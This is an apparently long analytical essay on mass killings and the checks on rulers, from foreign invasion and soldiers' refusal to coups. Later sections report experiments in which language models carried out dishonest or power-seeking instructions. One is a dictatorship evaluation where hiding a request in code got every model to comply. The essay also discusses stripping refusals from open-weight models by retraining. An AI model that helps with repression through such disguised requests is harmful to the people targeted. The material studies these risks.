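None of the main Allies went to war with Germany to save its victims. Britain and France declared war because Germany had invaded Poland, the Soviet Union fought because Germany attacked it in 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States that December. By the time the German army began its long retreat in early 1943, most of the six million Jews killed in the Holocaust were already dead. SSRC judges that domestic opposition played no significant role and that only the loss of territory restrained the Nazis. That restraint came late, since the Nazis were already losing the war when they deported Hungary's Jews in 1944.

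In 1971 Bangladesh was East Pakistan, more than 1,000 miles from the western half of the country, which controlled the army. That March, after a local party had won an election there on a promise of autonomy, the army attacked the region's politicians, students, professionals and Hindus. Tufts University's *Bangladesh* describes how India trained and armed Bengali fighters, took over joint command of them and its own troops that autumn, and expanded its operations across the border. Pakistan responded by bombing Indian airfields. India launched a full invasion on 3 December, and the Pakistani army surrendered on 16 December.

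India had the best claim of the four victors to a humanitarian motive. Its ambassador told the UN Security Council that it wanted to rescue the people of East Bengal. But there were also seven to ten million refugees in India, and the war was a chance to split its main rival in two, so it had strong reasons to invade even without any concern for the Bengalis. The killing continued almost to the last day of the war. On 14 December a pro-Pakistan militia rounded up and murdered writers, professors and doctors in Dhaka.

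The toll in Bangladesh is very uncertain. The estimate of almost 500,000 is extrapolated from births and deaths in one rural area with about 120,000 people. It includes deaths from hunger and disease, but it could not account for massacres concentrated in particular places, such as Dhaka's university. Claims of 1.5 to 3 million deaths have even less evidence. Bengalis also killed perhaps 50,000 Biharis, Muslims who had come from India after partition, and violence against them continued after the Indian victory.

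The Khmer Rouge began attacking Vietnam in 1977, though Vietnam was much stronger. They were also purging their own ranks, and some of the men they threatened fled to Vietnam and asked for help. Vietnam announced the creation of a Cambodian front in December 1978, invaded on Christmas Day and took the capital in January. Its main aims were to stop the border attacks and put a friendly government in power. Kiernan, a historian whose estimates Tufts University cites, puts the death toll from killing, hunger, overwork and disease under the Khmer Rouge at 21% of Cambodia's population. Although the invasion ended this, China, the United States and most other western countries backed the Khmer Rouge after their defeat, and the movement kept a place in Cambodia's UN delegation for years.

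Amin's fall began with mutinies in his own army. According to *Idi Amin*, a biography on History.com, some of the mutineers fled to Tanzania. Amin accused Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, of stirring up the trouble, and annexed a strip of Tanzanian land in November 1978. Nyerere's army drove Amin's troops out with the help of Ugandan exiles and went on to take Kampala, the capital, on 11 April 1979. Nyerere despised Amin, but his army invaded Uganda only after Amin had ruled for almost eight years and taken Tanzanian land. A common estimate of the deaths under Amin is 300,000, though Lowman (2020), in *Beyond Idi Amin*, says only that estimates run to hundreds of thousands.

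The invasion did not end mass killing in Uganda for long. Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown in 1971, returned to power. In 1983 and 1984, his army massacred civilians in the Luwero Triangle, north of Kampala. Tufts University treats these massacres as a separate case and attributes their end to domestic rebels.

In the three later cases, the victors took between two weeks and five months to win. The people under these regimes had waited much longer for anyone to invade, because for most of that time nobody with an army had a strong enough reason of their own to do so.

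### Rwanda's rebel army

Rwanda in 1994 is hard to classify as a foreign or domestic defeat, because the army that ended the genocide was Rwandan but came from abroad. Tutsi refugees in Uganda founded the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) in 1987. Several of its leaders had helped the rebel Yoweri Museveni take power in Uganda, and The New York Review of Books notes that one of them, Paul Kagame, had been Museveni's chief of military intelligence. The RPF invaded Rwanda in October 1990, and Uganda armed it for the next three and a half years.

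On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Hutu extremists began the genocide, and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) launched a new offensive. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, or 77% of those in the country. The genocide ended when the RPF captured Kigali in July. Tufts University codes this as defeat by domestic rebels. A researcher who gave more weight to the weapons and training the RPF got from abroad could call it partly a foreign defeat.

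The RPF wanted to win power as well as stop the genocide. It advanced through weaker regions first and then put pressure on Kigali, which may have been the best way to win the war but was not necessarily the fastest way to save people. The RPF also killed an estimated 25,000 to 45,000 people between April and August.

Kuperman (2003) argues in *Explaining the Ultimate Escalation in Rwanda*, partly from interviews with former rebels, that the RPF threatened the Hutu regime so severely that the regime retaliated with genocide. This doesn't excuse the killers, who could have fought the RPF without murdering unarmed neighbours. Killing has also worsened elsewhere when regimes faced defeat. According to Kiernan, the Khmer Rouge's most horrific slaughter came in their last six months in power, in the areas bordering Vietnam. NATO's bombing eventually made Milosevic give in over Kosovo in 1999,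 but it may first have sped up the atrocities it was meant to stop. Bellamy warns that arming rebels can lead to long civil wars full of atrocities, and says that a distasteful deal with the killers may save more lives.

Rwanda's genocide was also connected to other cases in the datasets. Tanzania's defeat of Amin let Obote return. Museveni's rebellion against Obote ended the Luwero massacres and gave the RPF's future leaders their military experience. In 1993, Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi murdered the country's first Hutu president, which convinced some Rwandan Hutus that they could never share power with Tutsis. The horror in Rwanda then helped persuade leaders in Burundi to be more moderate. There are few defeats to study, and several belong to the same regional history, so they aren't independent tests of what foreign armies do.

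### The regimes that nobody invaded

Germany, Pakistan, the Khmer Rouge and Amin all attacked another country before their final defeat, although India was already fighting inside East Pakistan when Pakistan bombed India. If they had kept the killing inside their own borders, they might well have been able to continue for longer. During the Great Leap famine, Mao gave no neighbour a comparable reason to invade. Indonesia's generals massacred suspected Communists in 1965 and 1966 and stopped only after eliminating the Communists as a political force.

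Purges may have made some of these regimes easier to defeat. Men who fled the Khmer Rouge asked Vietnam for help, and Ugandan exiles fought beside the Tanzanians. A ruler with a machine army would have fewer such defectors, though foreign states might have machine armies too.

No invader has ended mass killing in a state with nuclear weapons. None of the four defeated regimes had them, and neither did Rwanda. Pakistan built its bomb only after losing Bangladesh. Foreign forces have entered territory held by nuclear-armed states, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, but none has overthrown such a state's government.

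This record is weaker evidence than it looks that nuclear weapons protect such states from invasion, because only about ten states have had them and most of those were not killing their own people on a mass scale. Large states were also safe without them. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, and no country had invaded to free the Gulag's prisoners before then. China's first test came in 1964, after the famine. North Korea's came in 2006, almost sixty years after it opened its first camps. It already had an alliance with China and enough artillery to shell Seoul, so any country trying to close the camps by force would have risked a terrible war even without the bomb.

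## Records and experiments on refusal: soldiers, officials and AI systems

Even if no foreign army stops a killing, the ruler's own soldiers and officials may refuse to carry it out. Horthy could stop the deportation trains from Hungary when he changed his mind in 1944 because the gendarmes who filled them took orders from him. But most people ordered to kill have no one under their command, and an officer can usually replace them if they refuse.

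### The policemen at Józefów

Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, used the interrogations of 210 former members of a German police unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, to work out how it began killing Jews in occupied Poland. Most of the battalion's roughly 500 men were dockers, drivers and other workers from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before Hitler came to power, and only about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

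On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that they had to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people in the village of Józefów. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain berated him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others followed, so about one man in forty took up the offer.

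More men dropped out once the shooting began. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some hung around the trucks looking busy, and some fired past their victims until an officer excused them. In his later book on the battalion, Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting in ways like these; the rest kept shooting. When the officers saw that the shooting would not be finished by nightfall, they sent another company into the forest to join in, and by dusk all 1,500 people were dead.

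The men who refused suffered little for it. A lieutenant who had objected the day before was given a different job. He told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions without an explicit order, and he later went home and was promoted. Another man was given extra guard duty and passed over for promotion. But one vengeful officer assigned a man to a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anyone. Most of the killers also received little or no punishment. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Hamburg prosecutors tried fourteen of the battalion's men in 1967, and only five received prison terms.

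Two of the men who refused said they had businesses at home and did not need a police career. One who had kept shooting said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Many claimed not to have heard Trapp's offer. Hardly any of the men mentioned hatred of Jews, but they were talking to prosecutors and had good reason to play down any such hatred, as well as their freedom to choose.

Browning knows of no other commander who made such an offer, and concludes that the offer "did not matter", because the battalion still killed the people it had orders to kill. The Germans could also call on auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps, who in later operations usually drove people onto the trains while the policemen surrounded the ghetto. More than half of all Holocaust victims died in the eleven months from March 1942, and the Germans diverted almost no front-line troops to kill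 them.

### What Milgram's experiments add

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary Americans would hurt a stranger on command. An experimenter told each subject to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* reports that 26 of the first 40 subjects continued to the highest voltage.

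Later researchers have found similar obedience. Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts to protect his subjects, and 70% were ready to go further. On a French game show that copied the set-up, 80% of contestants gave the maximum shock. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people obeyed women in authority as readily as men.

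It is less clear why the subjects obeyed. Milgram thought that people under authority come to see themselves as mere instruments. But FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, points out that many subjects trembled, stuttered and tried to help the victim by stressing the right answer. According to a rival theory, "engaged followership", they carried on because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose.

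New work on Milgram's recordings casts doubt on both explanations. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 sessions to check whether subjects followed the whole procedure, not just the instruction to shock. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that those who kept giving shocks broke the other rules most of the time. Blind obedience or devotion to the science should have made them follow the rules more carefully.

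A more basic objection is that many of Milgram's subjects may not have believed they were hurting anyone. Jarrett (2017) reports evidence for this in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*. The police battalion at Józefów could not have doubted that it was killing people, so its conduct is better evidence of how people behave when the victims are real.

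The experiments are more useful for showing what makes refusal easier. People seem much more willing to refuse after seeing someone else do it. In one variation, two actors posing as fellow subjects refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 real subjects then continued to the end.

### The general who refused in 1989

In May 1989 China's leaders ordered the army to end the pro-democracy protests in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reports that a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online in late 2025.

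Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a transcript of Xu's trial. On 18 May Xu left hospital to receive his orders, which were to send 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing by 20 May. Xu replied that the leaders should deal with this mass political movement by political means. He said that soldiers in a battle know who the enemy is, but in Beijing good and bad people would be mixed together. He also warned that whoever carried out such a task might become a sinner in the eyes of history.

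But Xu did not try to stop the operation. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar and said someone else would have to command. He told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part.

The 38th Group Army entered Beijing on the night of 3 June without General Xu, who had refused to take part, and historians generally hold it responsible for much of the shooting. The troops arrived two weeks late mainly because crowds had blocked the roads on their first attempt. Xu got five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters* calls relatively lenient.

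The prosecutors worried about the effect of his example. They complained that leaflets in Tiananmen Square had called him a hero of democracy and that foreign newspapers had reported his refusal. The government never made his trial public.

Refusal spread further in Romania, where the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost the whole army, than in China, where the leaders lost one general. In December 1989 Ceaușescu ordered his forces to break up a crowd in Bucharest. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), explains that when protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed soon afterwards.

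### How often insiders bring dictators down

Svolik also counted how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish what happened to 303 of the rest:

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
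| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

About a third of all dictators left office in a way that Svolik excluded, so insiders removed somewhat under half of all dictators. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even when the army had no part in it. Other datasets define coups differently. One described in *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024.

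Elite defection is therefore a real danger to most dictators, but it was a weak constraint on Stalin and Mao, the two who matter most here. Svolik distinguishes rulers whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have become too powerful for that. Stalin after his purges and Mao after 1958 belong to the second group. A ruler usually reaches that position by taking a little more power at a time, which his allies tolerate because a rebellion might fail. The Great Terror helped remove the people who could have stopped Stalin from repeating it.

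Insiders may remove a ruler for reasons other than his cruelty. In 1964, Soviet insiders overthrew Khrushchev, who had released political prisoners and condemned Stalin's crimes.

### Why a coup is a problem of coordination

Even if most officers want a ruler gone, each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that joining a successful coup is worth 1 to an officer, joining a failed one is worth -9, and staying out is worth 0. He should join only if he thinks the coup is more than 90% likely to succeed. But that chance depends on how many other officers join, and they are making the same calculation. If they all expect the others to stay loyal, none of them joins, and the ruler survives even if they all want him gone.

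In *Seizing Power*, Singh applies this idea to 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. According to Australian Outlook, Singh argues that successful plotters bluff other officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. High-ranking plotters succeed more often. Controlling the few people who matter most also helps, as when Hua Guofeng's group used the leaders' own guards to arrest the Gang of Four.

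The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that loyalty matters too. In one of Singh's own examples, the coup collapsed because mid-level officers who supported the government arrested the plotters.

A ruler who understands this will try to stop officers from finding out what the others think. He can use informers, move commanders around and punish the first person who speaks up, as Mao did with Peng Dehuai at Lushan. He can also buy support, as Kim Jong Il did.

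Fear of losing support can change what a ruler does even if nobody ever rebels. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders who mainly fear the public tend to liberalise, while those who mainly fear their own elites concentrate power further. To test this, they estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from factors such as the leader's health. If they are right, fear of insiders can make a ruler more repressive, and a ruler with no reason to fear them might purge fewer people. But he would also have less reason to hold back from actions his elites opposed.

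### Do AI systems refuse more often than people?

The best direct comparison of people and AI systems is about cheating for small sums of money. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In one set, 390 people wrote instructions telling someone else how to report a series of die rolls, where higher reported numbers earned more money. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Another set used a task in which people could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross.

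Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though complying earned them more. The models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

Köbis and colleagues then tested six safeguards by adding each of three messages in each of two places. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. This is not very reassuring, because a ruler would have no reason to add a ban to his own orders.

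The gap in refusal rates between people and models may be smaller when the orders are serious. The human agents in these experiments gave up only a little money by refusing, and no officer or comrades were watching. Most of them refused to cheat, but most of the policemen at Józefów agreed to kill. The models tested are also old by now, and a model that fakes a die roll might still refuse to help with a massacre.

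The experiments also showed that people were less honest when they delegated to a machine. About 95% were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they could set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose complete honesty. A ruler who did not want to spell out a cruel order could likewise set a goal and leave the methods to the machine.

### Tests of requests for power and repression

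*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests to shift power. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. Average refusal rates across models ranged from about 1% to 35%.

The requests mentioned no illegal or violent methods, and some involved goals as ordinary as getting a rival's job, so these figures don't mean that the models would have helped with three-quarters of attempted coups. The models answered without reasoning first, and in a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made them refuse less often.

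Other researchers have asked AI systems more directly for help with repression. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests and got substantive guidance on 33. Some of the requests could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, so the result doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would help a secret police force.

The political scientist Andy Hall built *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026) to test whether models would help an authoritarian government. Some refused when he asked directly, but all complied when he hid the request in computer code. *The Alignment Tax*, from the blog Live in the Future, reports later refusal rates ranging from 91% for Claude Fable 5 to 0% for Llama 4 Maverick. If both figures are roughly right, a ruler could switch from the stricter model to the other one, much as officers replaced the policemen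 who stepped out.

A model's refusals can also help the ruler. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models on requests for material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about repressive countries and 14% of requests about other countries.

### Rules against helping with power grabs

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Like Hadshar, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a power grab has always needed. They want Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with a power grab, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

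The constitution describes what Anthropic hopes its models will do, so it isn't evidence of what they will do. It allows Claude to refuse to take part, but not to lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Xu's refusal was similar, since he passed on the order and let others carry it out. The limits are useful because an AI that fought its developers whenever it judged them to be wrong would be dangerous if its judgement was bad. But they also mean that someone could end a refusal by retraining the model.

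Refusal by an AI could still be more powerful than refusal by a soldier. A soldier has to guess whether others will join him, while a million copies of one model with the same training would probably all refuse the same order without needing to coordinate. By the same logic, removing the rule that makes the model refuse would remove it from every copy.

Anthropic can change Claude's constitution whenever it likes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi says he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because it will need correcting. Anthropic also has some specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully cover. A government could pressure the company, and a commentary from the University of Oxford notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War shortly after the constitution came out. A ruler could also train his own model, or download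 one with publicly released weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and train it not to refuse.

All of this would still need some people's help. The engineers who retrained the model and the staff who ran its computers could refuse. But they would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and a ruler could choose each of them for loyalty.

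## Evidence on motive: deliberate cruelty, negligence and the wish to punish

If a ruler had an AI that never refused orders, the suffering it caused would depend mainly on what he wanted. Mao might have saved many peasants if an AI had given him an accurate count of the harvest, while Stalin could have used one to find more people to shoot. Knowing which past deaths rulers intended therefore helps predict what a ruler would do with such an AI.

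Rulers lie about their motives and seldom write them down. But historians can often establish what a ruler knew, what he ordered, and what else he could have done.

### From intended killing to ignorance

| Motive | What the ruler wanted and knew | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended killing | He wanted the victims dead | The Great Terror | The execution quotas in Order 00447, and the later increases |
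| Accepted deaths | He knew people were dying and could have saved them, but wanted something else more | The Soviet famine in early 1933 | The order closing Ukraine's borders, and Stalin's letters |
| Reckless policy | He ignored an obvious risk of mass death | The Great Leap Forward in 1959 | Mao's remarks about hunger that spring, and his purge of Peng Dehuai |
| Ignorance | He did not know | Mao in early 1960, about the number of deaths | His shock at the report on Xinyang that October |

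Deaths in the wartime Gulag count as accepted, since its head knew that prisoners were starving and hid many of the deaths. In the Cultural Revolution, Mao encouraged persecution, but historians have found no national quota for killings like Stalin's. Many of the local authorities who ran the purges intended to kill. The scale fits North Korea and Xinjiang less well, because their governments mainly intend to imprison people. The leaked Xinjiang files contain orders for mass internment but none for mass killing.

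A ruler can move along this scale during a single famine. Mao was reckless when he launched the Great Leap Forward. He already knew about the hunger when he purged Peng in the summer of 1959, so by then he was close to accepting deaths. He may not have known how many people died the following winter, but his government found out before he acted. O'Neill, in *Xinyang was not the only place*, reports that Beijing sent two officials to Xinyang in February 1960, and that by May they had counted 700,000 abnormal deaths there. The report that shocked Mao came five months later. Either nobody had given him the earlier figure or he had not acted on it.

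Officials can also be crueller than the ruler they serve. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter describes a report about a man who had dug up a potato. His punishers cut off one of his ears, dropped a ten-kilo stone on his back and branded him. Dikötter estimates that officials tortured to death or summarily executed two to three million people during the Great Leap Forward. Ó Gráda finds the evidence of terror by local officials compelling but calls figures like these weakly supported guesses. Nobody has found an order from Mao for such mutilation. Obedient machines would have done it only if he wanted them to, so replacing those officials with machines could have spared their victims.

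### Did Stalin mean to starve Ukraine?

Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 range from 5 to 10.8 million, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine. In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), Robert Conquest described the famine as a terror that Stalin's government waged against Ukraine and its peasants. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft replied in *The Years of Hunger* that bad weather and mistaken policies had ruined the harvest, and that Stalin neither expected nor wanted a famine.

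The two sides are closer than this suggests. Davies and Wheatcroft cite a letter in which Conquest told them he did not believe Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine. Conquest thought Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent but put other Soviet interests first, which amounts to accepting the deaths.

Michael Ellman put more weight on Stalin's wish to punish. He argued that Stalin believed the peasants were deliberately withholding work and grain, and that he used hunger against them. The government kept exporting grain and did not ask for foreign help. Ellman considered its conduct a crime against humanity, but thought whether it was also genocide depended on the definition of genocide.

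Stalin's letters support Ellman on this point. In August 1932 he warned his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that the government "could lose Ukraine", where party committees in about fifty districts had spoken out against the grain quotas. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. That May, while people were dying in huge numbers, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the Soviet state. But no historian has found an order to create a famine.

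Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, used statistics to get around this gap in the documents, starting with whether there was enough food. Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state took less grain, 4.2 million tons instead of 7.7 million, but this still left rural people with only 0.5 kg each a day, when they needed about 0.78 kg. If all the grain had stayed in Ukraine, everyone there, including townspeople, could have had 0.79 kg. The other Soviet republics had grown enough to give their own people 1 kg a day. The government could therefore have prevented most of the deaths without starving anyone elsewhere.

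They then compared 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Among provinces with the same expected harvest per person and the same share of people in towns, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates in 1933. The difference between a province with only Ukrainians and one with none would have been 51 deaths per thousand people. The pattern also held in Russia and Belarus, where a quarter of the Ukrainians in the 19 provinces lived, but the researchers found nothing similar for other minorities or in the famine of 1892. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas, with a gap of 18 percentage points between an entirely Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians.

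Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower in the three republics together. Both percentages depend on attributing the whole link between ethnicity and death to biased policy, but grain procurement explains only about half of it. The ban on leaving and the seizure of other food could explain much of the rest, but so could something the researchers did not measure. They also left out Kazakhstan, where 1 to 1.5 million people died, because it has no reliable mortality data for those years.

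Collectivisation, which forced peasants into large state-controlled farms, also did great damage. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* cites Naumenko's earlier findings that the weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest and that districts with more collectivisation had more deaths.

The statistics are good evidence that the government treated Ukrainians worse, but they don't show when it decided to let them die. Under the plan it published in 1928, Ukrainian areas would already have kept less grain than other areas expected to grow the same amount. But if harvests had been as large as planned, everyone would have had enough to live on. Markevich and colleagues consider it possible that the government planned the deaths from the start. Or it may have meant only to punish Ukrainians by taking more of their surplus, and then kept taking grain when the harvest failed.

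The second account fits the evidence better. A government that had planned all along to kill Ukrainians would have had little reason to cut procurement by almost half or to send even the little aid it did. But the closed borders are hard to explain as a mistake, since they stopped hungry people from looking for food. In early 1933 Stalin was at least accepting mass death, and he was probably using it as a punishment. Better harvest figures would not have changed that, and a machine that guarded every road and railway would have let fewer people escape.

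### Did Mao say that half the people should die?

Dikötter's best-known evidence about Mao is a remark in the minutes of a March 1959 meeting in Shanghai. In his translation, Mao said that when there is not enough to eat, people starve, and "It is better to let half of the people die" so that the others can eat their fill. Dikötter reads this as a sign of Mao's indifference to human loss. He dates the remark to 25 March, when Mao also told the party to procure up to a third of the grain.

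The dispute is mainly over what Mao was talking about, since even a pro-Mao blog, Democracy and Class Struggle (2016), gives almost the same translation. The historian Anthony Garnaut argues that the half that had to die were industrial building projects. China had started more large projects than it had materials for, and Mao wanted to drop some so that workers could finish the others.

The surviving records make this plausible. A version from the Hebei provincial archives, dated 26 March, is titled *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production*. Bo was in charge of industrial planning. In the version quoted in Historydraft's *Mao Zedong*, the remark comes right after a statement that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap Forward. That would be a natural thing to say about sharing steel among too many projects.

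Mao was therefore probably using starvation as a metaphor, and the remark is poor evidence that he wanted peasants to die. But the blog greatly overstates the opposite case when it says the minutes show a champion of "mass democratic rights". Mao already knew about the hunger when he demanded a third of the grain, which supports the case that he was reckless even without the quotation.

Ó Gráda describes Mao's fault as "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions. This description fits 1958 and much of the winter of 1959 well, but it is too generous about Mao's conduct at Lushan.

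### Fanaticism and the deadliest atrocities

David Althaus and his co-authors think that intended harm is the best guide to future harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) lists 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. Ideological fanatics were largely responsible for eight of those ten, all except the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. The paper defines ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win.

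They then looked more closely at the events with over 500,000 deaths:

| Who was responsible | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | | Less than 3% |
| Fanatics, under any kind of regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatics, under any kind of regime | 40 million | 16% |

The last two rows classify the same deaths by motive, and about 15% of deaths are in neither.

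Althaus and colleagues say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of these classifications. A bigger problem is that the data include only atrocities, so they leave out fanatical governments that killed fewer people. The data can show that fanatics caused most of the deaths, but not how likely a fanatical government is to commit an atrocity.

They left out famines they considered accidental, including the Great Leap famine (about 30 million deaths) and the famines of British India (25 to 30 million). They kept the Ukrainian famine because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They argue that accidents reveal little about what people want for its own sake. As technology improves, people will be able to prevent more of the harm that nobody wants, as they have already done with much infectious disease and starvation. A growing share of the remaining harm will therefore be harm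 that somebody powerful wants.

Including these famines would change the percentages less than one might expect. If we count neither as the work of fanatics, the fanatics' share of deaths falls from 69% to about 56%. If we count the Great Leap famine as theirs, it falls to about 66%. There is a good case for counting it, because Mao's certainty made him reckless, and Althaus and colleagues themselves use the Great Leap Forward as an example of how dogma leads to disaster.

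Leaving the famines out matters more for prediction, because negligence can predict harm too. If technology makes feeding a village cost almost nothing, even a ruler who cares only slightly whether the villagers die will do it, so Althaus and colleagues are right that such deaths should become rarer. But a ruler who doesn't care at all might not bother, or might order his AI to produce as much steel as possible whatever happens to the workers. The AI could warn him that the workers would die, but Mao had warnings in 1959 and punished people for giving them.

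Factory farming is an example of harm that has grown with technology, although few people want the harm for its own sake. Farmers want to produce meat cheaply, and better technology has let them confine far more animals to do so. Althaus and colleagues call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, though they left it out of their data, partly for practical reasons.

### Killing as a strategy

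The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* (2004) that leaders usually order mass killing as a means to some other end, often after gentler methods have failed or seemed impractical. The Nazis, for example, planned to expel Europe's Jews before they decided to murder them all. Valentino also argues that mass killing doesn't require hatred across the whole society, because a small group of leaders and enough men willing to obey can carry it out.

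If Valentino is right, a ruler with a superintelligent AI might kill fewer people because he would have other ways to get what he wanted. In Guatemala, the army massacred villagers partly because it could not easily separate guerrillas from the people who fed them. A machine that could identify every guerrilla would have removed that reason. Stalin might have shot fewer people in 1937 if he had known who was actually plotting against him.

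But this depends on the ruler's goal. For a ruler who wants to stay in power, killing is one method among several. If a ruler wants a country without Jews or class enemies, a more capable AI could help him get rid of them by expulsion or murder. Germany kept sending Jews to Auschwitz in 1944, when it was losing the war and the deportations brought little military benefit. Valentino can explain this by saying that destroying the Jews had become one of Hitler's main goals, but then the fanatical goal explains the killing. His theory is most useful for predicting the behavior of rulers who kill for security, while Althaus and colleagues' account is more useful for rulers whose goal is to destroy or punish a group.

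### Who would want to punish people forever?

Some people may want others to suffer because they believe the suffering is deserved. To find out how common this is, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency. The survey included the statement that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

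Agreeing with this was not enough to count as wanting eternal punishment. Respondents also had to choose "forever" when a separate question asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and to say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The researchers did the same with two similar statements:

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
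| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

People who said they wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a test of sadism (correlation 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match) and on several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, so many people who said this were not unusually sadistic or fanatical.

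The percentages are less reliable than they look. The respondents came from online panels, where people earn more by answering faster, and some may have used the question to express their dislike of evil. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents passed the checks. Of those who did, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only about half of these also chose "forever" for the length of punishment. Because the answers are so inconsistent, the differences between countries don't mean much.

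The survey also provides little direct evidence about rulers. They are not a random sample of people, and nobody knows whether they are more or less likely to want eternal punishment. Still, if a tenth of ordinary people really want it, it would be surprising if no ruler ever did. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also much easier than building a torture chamber. Althaus and colleagues point out that an obedient superintelligence could remove much of this difference, since the ruler would only have to say what he wanted.

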